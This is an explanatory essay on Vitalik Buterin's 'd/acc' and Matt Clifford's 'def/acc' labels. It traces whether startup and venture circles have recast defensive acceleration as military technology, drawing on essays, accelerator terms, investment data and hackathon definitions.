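# Defensive acceleration as national defense technology in startup and venture circles

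## The two labels and the question they raise

Defensive acceleration is the idea that people should speed up the development of technologies that protect against threats, and favor them over technologies that make attacks easier. It goes by two labels, "d/acc" and "def/acc". Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in November 2023. In his version, protective technology should also spread power instead of concentrating it. "Def/acc", short for defensive acceleration, became a startup label in May 2024, when the investment company Entrepreneurs First announced a program for founders under that name.

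Over the same three years, venture investors put record sums into companies that make drones, sensors and weapons for governments. That industry also calls its field "defense", so someone who hears a founder talk about defensive acceleration could reasonably picture either a vaccine laboratory or a drone factory. It is unclear how far the label has come to mean military technology, and whether such technology fits Buterin's original aims.

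### What d/acc asks for

Buterin created Ethereum at 19, and Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, ranked it the second most valuable blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single company or government has to run it. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, described his program as extending the values behind such networks, such as decentralization and resistance to censorship, to other areas of technology.

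The original essay responded to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and to effective accelerationism, or e/acc. In the manifesto, Andreessen (2023), one of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capitalists, argued that everything good follows from growth and that technology is the only lasting source of growth. E/acc was a mostly online movement that wanted faster technological progress in every area, and Andreessen listed two of its pseudonymous accounts among his "patron saints".

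Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, accepted a good deal of this. He thought that delaying technology by even a decade would do enormous harm. But he disagreed with the accelerationists about direction. He argued that some technologies do good much more reliably than others, that some can undo harm that others cause, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not pick them out. Writers in the effective altruist movement already called this idea differential technology development, and "differential" is one of the words Buterin gave for the letter "d", along with defense, decentralization and democracy.

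By January 2025 Buterin had settled on a full wording, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". To qualify, a technology must shift the offense-defense balance toward the defender without giving more power to a central authority. The balance is how hard it is to attack compared with defending. Buterin argued that the two conditions belong together because free and loosely organized societies do best where defense is easy, and where it is hard the strongest tend to rule. He gave the example of mountains, which protected Switzerland and Zomia, the uplands of Southeast Asia whose peoples long lived outside any state, while the open Eurasian steppe had no such barrier.

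The program covers four fields, two physical and two digital. Buterin divides the physical world by scale. The large-scale field is infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, such as satellite internet or local supplies that do not depend on long international chains. The small-scale field is biology, which includes vaccines, early detection of epidemics and cleaner indoor air. He divides the digital world by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They readily agree about a thief who breaks into a digital wallet, and computer security is the field that defends against such people. Buterin's favorite tool there is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove one fact, such as citizenship of a country, without revealing anything else. People agree much less readily about a misleading post, which falls under information defense. One example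 of that field is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that attaches corrections approved by users across the political spectrum.

Buterin's defensive acceleration also includes privacy, but a reader who knew only the slogan could miss this because privacy is not one of the "d" words. It is included as part of computer security, and because Buterin fears that automated surveillance will leave a government's opponents nowhere to hide.

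Within two days of the essay's publication, Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin thought profit alone would misdirect investment but did not specify what changes to the market would correct this. Safety is often a public good. Many people benefit from it, but hardly anyone can charge them for it, so private suppliers provide too little.

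### Accelerators, venture funds and the defense business

Matt Clifford of Entrepreneurs First proposed to fill part of that gap with companies. In *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024), he defined def/acc as "building technology to protect us from the biggest threats we face", recommended Buterin's essay and Nielsen's notes, and invited founders to London that September.

Entrepreneurs First is an accelerator, a program that gives new founders money, training and introductions, usually for a share in the company. In 2024, it gave participants a stipend for 12 weeks while they looked for cofounders and ideas, and got an option to invest at the end. If it used the option, it paid $125,000 for 8 percent of the company, valuing it at about $1.56 million. It also invested a further $125,000 that would convert into shares in a later funding round. The companies then spent another 12 weeks preparing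 for outside investors. Some accelerators take no share, including the one at Cummings Research Park, a technology park in Alabama, which runs a 12-week course for five companies at a time and charges no fees.

The outside investors are mostly venture funds. A venture fund is a pool of money that managers raise from others, such as pension funds, endowments and wealthy individuals, and use to buy shares in young companies. Most of those companies will return little, so the managers look for the few that can grow enough to make up for the rest. According to the legal notice under Andreessen's manifesto, investors in his firm's funds can lose everything they put in. Investors can also attach conditions to their money. Fortune (2024) reported that some funds avoid military business because agreements with their investors restrict investment in weapons makers.

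Defense technology here means products made mainly for armed forces, border agencies or intelligence services. The customer defines the category, so it includes products for both attack and defense. *Military Innovation*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, takes for granted that only states buy military equipment, and adds that they also test it and finance much of its development. A dual-use product has both civilian and military customers or uses. The Alabama program, for instance, asks for products that can sell in both markets.

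Founders have some freedom in how they describe their companies. *Defence Tech Is Having a Moment*, a 2025 newsletter from Rare Founders, advised readers that a product they could position as dual-use would open up a new pool of investors. It included energy independence, food and supply chain security in the same "resilience tech" ecosystem as defense. Buterin's physical field contains much the same things. A company that stores energy for a village could therefore be counted as both a defense startup and a d/acc project.

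### Two meanings of "defense"

"Defense" ordinarily means protecting people from harm, but in government it refers to a department whose budget pays for bombers as well as protective equipment. A technology can fit one meaning without the other. A vaccine protects people even if no defense ministry buys it, and investors class long-range missiles as defense technology even though their main use is to attack. Counter-drone systems, which detect, jam or destroy hostile drones, can fit both meanings. For example, the American company Anduril makes the Anvil, which rams hostile drones in the air.

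Neither label excludes military technology. Buterin's category of physical defense includes anti-missile systems, although he thinks civilian infrastructure is more underrated. Clifford includes military technology in def/acc but doesn't limit it to that, writing that it "isn't (just) about technology for the military".

In Buterin's two examples, mountains helped the Swiss state hold off other states, but they helped people in Zomia hold off states altogether. A radar that lets a small country resist a large one could serve the Swiss kind of defense. It would spread power among governments, though it would also give that country's government more power at home. Equipment that only governments buy seems unlikely to serve the Zomian kind. So selling a product to an army does not by itself put it outside d/acc, but it does raise the question of whom the product protects, and from whom.

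### From the essay to the investment boom

Buterin published his essay on 27 November 2023, and Clifford announced the def/acc program on 20 May 2024. On 5 January 2025 Buterin restated d/acc with its full list of adjectives, and this time he explained what goes wrong when someone drops one.

Defense tech funding set a record in 2025, according to Ruitenberg (2026) in *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025*. In October 2026, Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026) put the sector at 11.1 percent of all European venture investment. Garfinkle (2026), in *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter*, reported a warning from two investors that "tourist" money was chasing signals rather than capabilities. If they are right, founders have had good reason to care about how they label their products.

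This order of events doesn't show that the labels caused the boom or that the boom changed the labels. Stanford's *VC Visionaries*, notes from a discussion with investors, attributes the investment to rivalry between states, advances in AI and the success of companies such as Anduril and the data firm Palantir. *Military Innovation* points to looser ethical criteria for investing in defense. These causes would have operated without either label.

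Governments also run accelerators, whose names are easily confused with defensive acceleration. NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) took in 150 innovators in 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO's DIANA Launches 2026 Program to Accelerate Defense Innovation*. The European Commission's *New EUDIS Defence Business Accelerator Call* (2026) offered places to 20 companies. "Accelerator" in these names means a training program for companies and implies no view about which technologies the world should speed up, so a search for "defense" next to "accelerator" will find many programs unrelated to Buterin's idea.

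Buterin himself does not seem to have changed his position, so any shift in the meaning of defensive acceleration probably came from other people. In 2025 he wanted technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 28 November 2026), he made the same objection to AI companies that justify racing ahead by their own good intentions. That essay is about AI laboratories, not arms makers, but nothing in it suggests that he has dropped the condition about central power.

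### Three claims about reinterpretation

To say that startup and venture circles have "reinterpreted" defensive acceleration could mean any of three things:

- (a) People put the label on weapons or on products for border control.
- (b) People keep the word "defensive" but drop decentralization and privacy.
- (c) People merely associate the label with defense technology, because the same individuals, funds and events deal in both.

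Claim (b) can be true even when no weapons are involved. Buterin described this variant in 2025. His extreme example was a hypothetical society in which everyone wears a tag that continuously uploads audio and video for machines to interpret, and his milder one was biotechnology that companies keep closed to public scrutiny. He also knew of people who did the opposite, keeping decentralization but giving their focus as "OFFENSE", and still called themselves d/acc. Within 14 months of the first essay, the label was loose in more than one way.

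Claim (c) is the weakest and the easiest to mistake for the others. It is true if a vaccine founder and a missile founder share a conference stage, even if both use the terms exactly as Buterin does. Claim (a) requires that a company make a weapon or a border system, and that the company, its investor or its accelerator call it d/acc or def/acc.

The available evidence comes in several kinds, and they bear on different claims.

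| Kind of evidence | What it can help to settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Founding essays | What Buterin meant, and so what counts as a departure | Whether anyone departed from it |
| Program documents | (b), from how organizers define the idea; (a), where they invite military products | What the founders went on to build |
| Lists of companies | (a), from the products that carry the label | Whether the founders care about decentralization |
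| Investment data | (c), where the same funds back both sorts of company | (a) and (b), since investors sort companies by market and not by label |
| Theory and battlefield cases | Whether a military product under the label can still favor the defender | How people use the label |
| Disputes over state power | (b), on surveillance and central control | Whether the companies involved use the label at all |

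Evidence about one label does not automatically apply to the other. If a company from Clifford's program sells to an army, the sale is some evidence about def/acc in startup circles, but little evidence about d/acc unless Buterin or people who follow his program have also endorsed the company.

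## What Buterin's essays say about armies and weapons

Any claim that startup circles have moved away from d/acc depends on where Buterin originally stood on armies and weapons. He discusses them in short passages of the 2023 essay, the January 2025 restatement and a July 2025 reply to a forecast about AI, and in a 2024 interview. None of the essays in which he set out d/acc is mainly about armies or weapons.

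### Doubts about military enthusiasm

Buterin shared much of the effective accelerationists' outlook, but in 2023 he felt "particularly ambivalent" about their enthusiasm for military technology. He understood their enthusiasm because the United States was making weapons that Ukraine immediately used to defend itself, which made it easy to see the technology as a force for good.

His doubt was about the longer term. He argued that enthusiasm for military technology in general requires believing that the leading technological power will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future. For e/acc supporters that power was the United States, so he asked whether supporting e/acc required being an "America maximalist", someone who bets that the American government will go on behaving well and that the country will stay ahead. If either bet fails, the best weapons in the world will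 belong to a bad American government or to some other government.

Buterin objects to trusting whoever controls the weapons. He did not write that arming Ukraine was a mistake or that countries should do without armies. The crypto news site Unchained described him as "viscerally repulsed" by the enthusiasm, but his own word, "ambivalent", fits the passage better.

Buterin was more alarmed by armies of robots. A ruler who wants to start a war or crush a protest needs people to carry out the orders, and people can refuse. Buterin credited people who refused with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the opening of the Berlin Wall and saving lives during the Holocaust. Robots would remove this check. In his example, a dictator gets drunk at 10 p.m., gets angry about posts on Twitter at 11, and has a robotic fleet attacking civilians in a neighboring country before midnight.

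He also quoted a pseudonymous writer, 0xAlpha, who observed that rulers have always had to give their people a reason for going to war, if only a pretext. Hitler, for example, spent years persuading Germans first. Nielsen wrote that he had largely missed this point, and that even dictators have needed some political legitimacy to sustain a war for months or years.

Buterin's argument about robots applies whether a government buys them for attack or defense, since it could turn a defensive force on its own citizens. But his argument is about whole armies, and he did not discuss cases such as guns that automatically shoot down incoming drones. Those guns replace soldiers in a task that few would refuse on grounds of conscience.

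### From mountains to freedom

Buterin's case for defensive technology starts from geography. Mountains make a country hard to invade, so small communities there, like those of Zomia, can survive without matching their neighbors' armies or submitting to a strong protector. They have less need to concentrate power and can leave more of it with their members. Switzerland leaves a great deal of power to its cantons, or provinces, and decides major questions by referendum. Buterin added that many people there do not even know who the president is.

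The same reasoning leads to the opposite result on the open steppe, where people cannot rely on defense and so have a reason to attack first or to accept the rule of whoever is strongest. Buterin described this outlook as "conquer or be conquered" in the 2024 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

Buterin borrowed a related comparison from the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts sea powers with continental ones. Water keeps out armies but lets merchants through, a combination he thought ideal for human flourishing. People cannot all move to the Alps or to an island, but he argued that they can build technology that makes them harder to attack, so that the world comes to "look more like mountains and rivers".

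The argument is plausible, but it rests on a handful of cases, and Buterin attributed Switzerland's survival partly to "excellent political strategy". He also told 80,000 Hours that sea powers such as the British Empire were more likely to value freedom and trade, but Britain conquered a large part of the world while safe on its island. A country that is easy to defend can still attack others, and a missile shield could protect a government while it does so.

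In January 2025, Buterin gave another counterexample, the castle. He wanted defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castle walls made defense easier, but the lord who owned them also ruled the people who sheltered behind them. Modern air defense is similar because, unlike the mountains that protect Switzerland and Zomia, a missile battery has an operator who decides which places it covers. Technology that favors the defender may therefore still fail the other half of Buterin's test, by giving whoever controls it power over the people it protects.

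Buterin also connected defense with freedom within a community, arguing that people who can protect themselves have less need to punish others. Communities find it hard to punish harmful behavior fairly, so they tend to hand the job to a central board. Buterin had seen how sensitive the matter is at Gitcoin, a program that distributes grants within the Ethereum community, where lots of people hated his proposal to let people pay to reduce a project's funding. Better defenses, such as faster vaccines, would reduce the pressure to go after people who spread a disease. He did not want to rely on self-protection everywhere, and wrote that nobody wants a world in which everyone has to wear body armor.

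### Missile defense and sturdier infrastructure

Buterin prefers resilient infrastructure but does not reject missile defense. He wrote in 2023 that such infrastructure is more underrated than "iron domes", which are named after the Israeli system that shoots down rockets.

Buterin ranked missile defense as less underrated than infrastructure, without excluding it. "Underrated" compares something's value with the attention it gets, so someone could agree that people neglect infrastructure more than missile defense and still want to buy interceptors.

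He had two reasons for his preference. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation, so communities that can feed and power themselves would save many lives. Such tools are also unlikely to be useful for attack. His example of infrastructure that already worked was Starlink, the satellite internet service that had helped keep Ukraine connected for a year and a half. Starlink is an awkward example for an advocate of decentralization, because a single company, SpaceX, runs it.

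Buterin classed nuclear weapons as favoring offense and nuclear power as neutral. He accepted that some technologies could be both offensive and defensive, or change from one to the other over time, but he gave no procedure for classifying something like a small drone, which can carry a camera or a bomb.

In November 2024, Buterin helped organize *d/acc Discovery Day*, a day of talks on d/acc. The program note lists seven themes, including pandemic prevention, decentralized AI and "Physical Resilience", but not the military side of d/acc. This suggests his interest lay elsewhere, although a one-day event has to leave a lot out.

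### The 2024 interview

Buterin came closest to endorsing military technology in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said that one could think of large-scale defense "in a purely military context". As an example, he said that Ukraine had no navy but had very cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. He said that if technology made every island impossible to attack, "maybe that's good".

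Ukraine did this by sinking ships, so Buterin seems to have judged the weapons by whom they helped. By that standard, even a destructive weapon could count as defensive when a weaker country uses it to hold off a stronger one.

But he immediately warned that military technology can easily have unintended consequences. A person might start working on it because of Ukraine, and a year later something completely different is happening in Gaza. He was "very sceptical" of picking one player and trusting it to remain both good and dominant, two bets he had also questioned in 2023. Then he turned to solar power for villages and local food production.

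Elsewhere in the interview, he said many people might accept their own government taking over the world. To test their trust in governments, he suggested they imagine a major government chosen at random doing so instead.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also asked about an argument by the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai expected AI to speed up many kinds of technology at once, and thought that just one favoring attackers could be enough to cause disaster. Buterin replied that strong defense in one area can make up for weakness in another. He said cannons made castles useless, but he was not sure that warfare as a whole favors attackers more today than it did 1,000 years ago. If he is right, the balance depends on many technologies together, so a company cannot prove it has shifted the balance just by showing that its product protects something.

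Buterin foresaw that people might misuse his label. He said that when he publishes a recommendation, people in the Ethereum community tend to describe whatever they were already doing as part of his vision, so the result is about 10 percent new behavior and 90 percent new description. Accelerationists could do the same by claiming to build the defensive version of a technology. He thought a good slogan needed "teeth", and that the people enforcing it should care more about its goals than about profiting from their existing work. He did not propose any way to enforce his own, so a weapons company can call itself d/acc without permission, though this is not evidence that any company has relabeled its weapons this way.

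### Dropping one element at a time

In January 2025 Buterin explained d/acc by removing decentralization, defense and acceleration in turn, and describing what remained.

People who want defense without acceleration try to stay safe by slowing down technology or economic growth. Buterin objected that delay does harm and that whoever cheats will get ahead unless a totalitarian government stops them. He granted that efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons had succeeded so far, but did not think such strategies could work forever. Companies that develop new weapons plainly do not belong in this group.

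Without defense, d/acc is a decentralized form of e/acc. Buterin put d/acc supporters whose focus was "OFFENSE" in this category, along with more moderate enthusiasts for decentralized AI. Spreading power may prevent one group from ruling the world, but where attack is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying in charge permanently.

The people in the "OFFENSE" group had kept decentralization and given up defense, the opposite of what a company does when it builds air defenses for a ministry. They showed no sign of moving toward the state, so the word "OFFENSE" is not evidence that d/acc was already becoming a label for the arms industry.

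Most national defense systems are protective but not decentralized. A missile shield, for example, protects people, but one government decides how to use it. Buterin objected that the central authority is often itself the source of danger. Citing Covid, he wrote that research funded by major governments may have caused the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

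Buterin described central control as a spectrum, so some state purchases may be less objectionable than others. A government can learn far more about its citizens from a national network of cameras than from a battery of interceptors.

Some military products fit none of these variants because they lack two of the elements. A long-range missile controlled by one government, for example, is neither decentralized nor clearly defensive. That leaves only acceleration, and acceleration alone is a return to the kind of military enthusiasm that Buterin questioned in 2023.

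Buterin wanted to keep people safe without relying on "the good guys". That requires tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying, so that they do limited harm if the wrong person gets hold of them. An air filter only cleans the air, even if a tyrant owns it. An armed drone could do much more harm in the wrong hands, even if its first owner was a democracy under attack.

### Armies, AI and local control

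Buterin thought that if a superintelligent AI caused a catastrophe, a military would most likely be responsible. Militaries had shown in biology that they were willing to do frightening things and could easily make mistakes. Yet governments that pass AI safety rules would by default exempt their own armed forces and the companies that work closely with them.

Buterin therefore looked for rules that make exemptions difficult. He suggested that large AI chips should need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running, with at least one of those bodies having no military ties. Each approval would cover all the chips or none, so a government could not shut down everyone else's chips while keeping its army's chips running. He also criticized export controls on chips because they rest on the idea that "we trust our side, but not the other side".

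He took this further in July in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, and in one version a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin called "military-adjacent actors" the main source of risk. He expected them to push for exemptions from any treaty on advanced hardware, and wrote that "this must not be allowed". He was writing about advanced AI, so the passage applies much more to a startup that develops such AI for an army than to one that makes radars. In 2026 he backed the AI company Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its technology, according to DL News' *Vitalik Buterin backs Anthropic in White House clash*.

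The July essay also has Buterin's most specific remarks about who should run physical security, which he said includes protection against drones as well as disease. He argued that humanity would have a chance in the scenario only if "localized authority" ran physical security, so that one AI could not control or disable everything at once. He worried that governments might "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", and preferred a mix of locally developed and open-source technology.

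Buterin wrote of countries, cities and "other security zones" as separate units that could each defend themselves, which partly clarifies what he meant by central power. A national government can therefore count as local when the threat is an AI that controls the rest of the world, even though it is still the center for its own citizens.

Buterin also wanted more defense that would "armor the sheep", making possible victims harder to hurt, and less that would "hunt down all the wolves", finding every attacker first. Some people think hunting would require one dominant power to watch everyone, and Buterin doubted that it could work in a world without such a power. He referred to the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel threatened, so they arm too. A powerful AI could also take over a central system and use it to attack. He did not rule out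 hunting altogether, though, and he called his arguments speculative.

### Which military products fit

Anti-missile and counter-drone systems have the best case for being part of d/acc, since Buterin named both kinds of protection himself. The case is stronger if many countries or cities can make and run their own systems than if they all rent the same one from a single supplier.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because d/acc favors open technology and armies usually keep their designs secret. They have some reason to, since an enemy who knows how an interceptor works may find a way around it. Balvi, the fund Buterin set up to fight Covid and other airborne diseases, requires its projects to be open source, and the crypto news site ForkLog later summarized d/acc as "the development of open protective technologies". Openness is one reason he wants grants to pay for work that is hard to sell.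 Buterin did not say whether he would make an exception for armies.

Buterin's essays conflict most clearly with nuclear weapons, armies of robots that would obey any order, and military AI programs exempt from the rules that bind everyone else. In computer security, he expected that good software would eventually leave few flaws to exploit. He disagreed with those who think governments can do little better than patch flaws as they appear and stockpile undisclosed ones to deter attackers.

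Buterin took no position on most ordinary weapons. A company that sells attack drones to a small democracy could cite his remark about the Black Sea Fleet, and its critics could cite what he said next about Gaza. These essays don't discuss border-control equipment. A sensor tower at a border might warn a country of an invasion or help it track refugees. His principles would favor the first use much more than the second, but he offered no rule for a product that does both.

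## How accelerators and investors describe defensive acceleration

Buterin never said which ordinary weapons count as defensive, so anyone who built a program around his idea had to decide what to include. Matt Clifford had to make that decision in May 2024, when he invited founders to join def/acc at Entrepreneurs First. Microsoft and several AI safety groups later borrowed the wording of his launch post, so it is the best source for seeing how the idea changed when investors adopted it.

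### The spear and the shield

Clifford named four threats: pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war. He saw two ways to deal with a dangerous technology. People can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield" by building something that protects against it. Def/acc is the second approach. He came to it after advising the British government in 2023 on creating its AI Safety Institute and co-leading the negotiations for the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. When he returned to Entrepreneurs First, he asked himself what he could do about the same risks in the private sector.

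His first example of a shield was a military one. He had read Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, and remarked that with better missile defense it would have ended happily after a few pages. He then added that def/acc "isn't (just)" about the military, and called for better pandemic detection, vaccine development and cyber defense. His definition therefore covers both military and civilian products, but he gave no rule for distinguishing defensive military products from offensive ones.

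Clifford also wrote that better defensive technology is "close to a free lunch", whatever one thinks of regulation. Buterin was more wary of it, because whoever controls a defense can rule the people it protects, as a lord can rule the people inside his castle. Clifford did not discuss who would own or operate the products he hoped to fund.

Buterin was also more willing to slow down dangerous technology. He found one criticism of his first essay most compelling: members of the AI safety community argued that superintelligent AI might be only a few years away, which would leave too little time to build all the defenses unless AI development was also slowed. Buterin replied in January 2025 that he would start with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One of his proposals falls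 between restricting dangerous technology and building defenses. It would make owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacked it and used it to do catastrophic harm. This would give owners a strong reason to secure their equipment, and presumably to buy from the sort of company Clifford was looking for.

### What Clifford kept of the letter "d"

Clifford's own text uses only one of Buterin's four "d" words, "defensive." The differential idea appears only in a passage he quotes from Buterin's first essay. He does not mention decentralization, democracy or privacy.

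The quotation ends mid-sentence, just before Buterin says that maximizing profit would not automatically lead to the right technologies. The missing half is awkward for an accelerator that buys shares in companies and hopes they will become valuable. Clifford linked to the whole essay and recommended it, so he was hardly hiding the point. But he proposed finding the protective technologies that could also be good businesses, a narrower project than Buterin's.

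Clifford's recruitment notice was short and linked to a long explanation of decentralization, so the missing words do not prove that he rejected the ideas. But a founder who read only the notice could have proposed a national surveillance network to detect terrorists without contradicting anything in it.

Clifford's five questions for founders give a better idea of what he wanted:

- What would make a world with millions or billions of capable AI agents go well?
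- What will governments need against terrorists and others with much stronger tools for cyberattack?
- How can people keep a shared sense of reality when others are trying to mislead them?
- What could preserve or increase human agency in a world of powerful AI?
- How can technology prevent, detect or soften another pandemic, natural or engineered?

Only the question about terrorists mentions governments as users, and police forces or intelligence agencies might use the products it calls for as easily as armies. The question about shared reality is close to Buterin's ideas, since Clifford suggested "Community notes for everything" as an answer and Community Notes was one of Buterin's examples. None of the five questions is about missiles or drones. They also leave out local energy and food supplies, which Buterin thought people neglected most.

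Clifford came closest to Buterin's concern with power when he asked about human agency, but he asked about it only in relation to AI. Buterin used the same phrase in 2025 for a broader aim, which he traced to Europe's Pirate Party movements of the late 2000s. He wanted people to be free from interference by other citizens, governments and superintelligent machines, and to have the knowledge and resources to shape their own lives. A tool that helps a government watch for terrorists might satisfy Clifford's second question while working against agency in Buterin's sense.

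### The advisers and the deal

Clifford promised founders access to well-connected speakers and advisers. LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman was to launch the program with him in London on 30 May. Clifford also named Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; Kate Bingham, the former chair of Britain's Vaccine Taskforce; Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic; Patrick Vallance, the British government's former chief scientific adviser; and Jason Matheny, a former national security official who ran the research institute RAND.

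Bingham, Vallance and Matheny had all held government posts, so they could teach founders how officials think and what governments might buy. But Bingham and Vallance were best known for their part in Britain's response to Covid, which fits the program's interest in pandemics better than an interest in weapons. Clifford introduced none of the advisers as a specialist in privacy or decentralized networks. He said more names would follow, so the list shows his first choices rather than everyone the founders met.

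Def/acc companies got the accelerator's usual two payments of $125,000. The second came with a "most favored nation" clause, which normally lets an investor claim any better terms the company gives later investors of the same kind. Clifford said def/acc would differ from the usual program in a few ways: he would run it himself and advise each team, it would have its own speakers, and a few teams already building a product could join and get their money at the start instead of after 12 weeks. He did not ask companies to publish their designs, limit the data they collected or avoid particular customers. A def/acc company thus had the same financial reasons to grow as any other company in the accelerator.

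### Microsoft's version and Clifford's later summary

Microsoft became the exclusive cloud provider for the program's autumn cohort, offering its startups up to $350,000 in computing credits. Its announcement repeats Clifford's list of threats with small changes, along with his argument that more technology is often the best answer to technological risk. Like his post, it mentions human agency, but it adds the aim of "the preservation of democratic values and open institutions".

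This brings back one of Buterin's four words, but in a weaker sense. Buterin wanted the technology itself to leave power spread among many people. A company can support democratic values while running a product that it alone controls. Microsoft was advertising such a product, its cloud, and startups that use it depend on Microsoft's data centers. The announcement mentions neither decentralization nor privacy. It is also poor evidence of how Clifford chose founders, because it is a sponsor's publicity.

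On his personal website in 2026, Clifford described def/acc much more briefly, writing that in 2024 he had run a program for founders whose companies would "make a future with powerful AI go well". He no longer mentioned pandemics, nuclear war or missile defense, and he used the word "defensive" only as part of the label.

If Clifford's description has shifted, it has moved toward AI safety and away from the military. Any shift is modest, because he had already called AI the area where def/acc seemed particularly valuable, and Microsoft had called the group an "AI cohort". His job may also have influenced what he emphasized. He was the British prime minister's adviser on AI until the summer of 2025. By 2026 he led international affairs at Anthropic and still chaired Entrepreneurs First, but was no longer an executive there.

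### Def/acc among AI safety groups

People working on AI safety were interested in the program before it began. Apart Research, which organizes research hackathons, held a weekend event on whether companies could make AI safer while earning a profit. According to *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*, one of its collaborators was a member of the "upcoming def/acc cohort". Apart wanted startups that would profit only by improving safety and would not compete with the leading AI laboratories. *Hacking away at p doom* describes a later event of this kind, which Clifford opened ("p doom" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Each project at that event had to contribute to AI safety or security and be able to grow large enough to interest venture investors.

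Both accounts use "def/acc" as the name of Clifford's cohort. By November 2025 it had become a more general term. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, held a one-day hackathon under that name in San Francisco and, with Apart, a three-day one in London. BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025), the San Francisco invitation, argues for defensive acceleration on the grounds that someone can copy an offensive use of AI in seconds, while the defense against it may take years to build. BlueDot Impact's *def/acc hackathon* (2025), the London invitation, makes the same case in almost the same words.

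BlueDot's suggested themes were AI, biology, computer security, and "Privacy, Trust, and Coordination", which included defenses against intrusive AI and ways to share information about threats without exposing private data. Privacy thus returned to def/acc 18 months after Clifford's post, which had not mentioned it. Neither invitation has a military theme. The San Francisco one calls AI "dual use", but only in the sense that people can use it for good or ill, so a search for that phrase to find companies with military customers would wrongly include the event.

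Halcyon Futures, which sponsored both hackathons, says it helps leaders build "a secure and resilient world" for an age of transformative AI. A defense fund could use much of the same language, but Halcyon focuses on AI, and the hackathons had civilian themes.

Local groups in Canada hosted further sites for Apart's hackathon and stayed closer to Clifford's text. The Montreal invitation, *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon* by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, copies his definition nearly word for word but drops nuclear war from the threats. In its Toronto invitation, also titled *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon*, Trajectory Labs asked for people who thought strengthening the shield "as important as blunting the spear". Clifford had presented the shield as his preferred option, so the Toronto group gave regulation more credit than he had.

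The Montreal group also complained that "offensive capabilities are democratizing rapidly", meaning that more people can get hold of them. Buterin shared this worry, but he worried at least as much about power in too few hands. Someone who fears only the spread of dangerous tools may find central control of them reassuring, so a civilian def/acc project can be as far from Buterin's program as a military one.

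### D/acc in the Ethereum community

Groups that write "d/acc" rather than "def/acc" tend to keep Vitalik Buterin's other conditions. Devcon (2024), the Ethereum conference that hosted a day of talks on d/acc, put decentralization and democracy first in its description of the event. In human.tech's *What is d/acc* (2026), the Holonym Foundation, which builds digital identity and payment tools, goes further by calling for technology that solves problems without creating new central authorities. The foundation's own principles include "privacy by default".

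The foundation also differs from Clifford in counting governments among the attackers. Its examples of danger include governments using authoritarian technology against their citizens and shutting down the internet during protests. In Clifford's question about terrorists, the government is the one that needs protective tools. Armies and border agencies would be unlikely to buy most of what the foundation describes.

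Holonym nevertheless illustrates Buterin's worry that people would attach his slogan to whatever they were already doing. The foundation ends its explanation of d/acc by presenting its own products as "Purpose Built for d/acc". They may well fit, since self-sovereign identity, in which people hold their own credentials, is close to Buterin's interests, but the seller's description is not enough to establish that.

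*The d/acc Ecosystem*, which Owocki and Schmachtenberger wrote for Gitcoin, the Ethereum grants program, made the same complaint about the whole field, saying that nobody had checked which projects were defensive and which were "acceleration wearing a defensive mask". Checking would take evidence beyond a mission statement, such as what a company built, who bought it and who could see the data it gathered. Clifford wrote his definition before choosing his founders, and the hackathon organizers wrote theirs before anyone had started work.

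The definitions can at least show what organizers were asking for. In the table, "civilian" means a description names no military use, and "mixed" means it names both civilian and military uses.

| Source and date | Label | Own wording | Decentralization or privacy | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford, May 2024 | def/acc | "building better defensive technology" | Neither | Mixed |
| Microsoft, undated | def/acc | "technology that protects against some of the most significant risks" | Neither | Civilian |
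| Devcon, November 2024 | d/acc | "differential accelerated progress, and defensive tech" | Decentralization | Civilian |
| BlueDot Impact, San Francisco, November 2025 | def/acc | "accelerate defenses to big risks, so we get the benefits" | Privacy | Civilian |
| BlueDot Impact, London, November 2025 | def/acc | "accelerate defensive technologies to make sure humanity reaches a glorious future" | Privacy | Civilian |
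| Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, undated | def/acc | "strengthening the shield" | Neither | Civilian |
| Trajectory Labs, undated | def/acc | "leverage points we have for managing AI risk" | Neither | Civilian |
| human.tech, January 2026 | d/acc | "improve defense over harm and distribute power" | Both | Civilian |
| Owocki and Schmachtenberger, undated | d/acc | "keep the blast radius of offensive technologies contained" | Decentralization | Civilian |
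| Clifford, 2026 | def/acc | "make a future with powerful AI go well" | Neither | Civilian |

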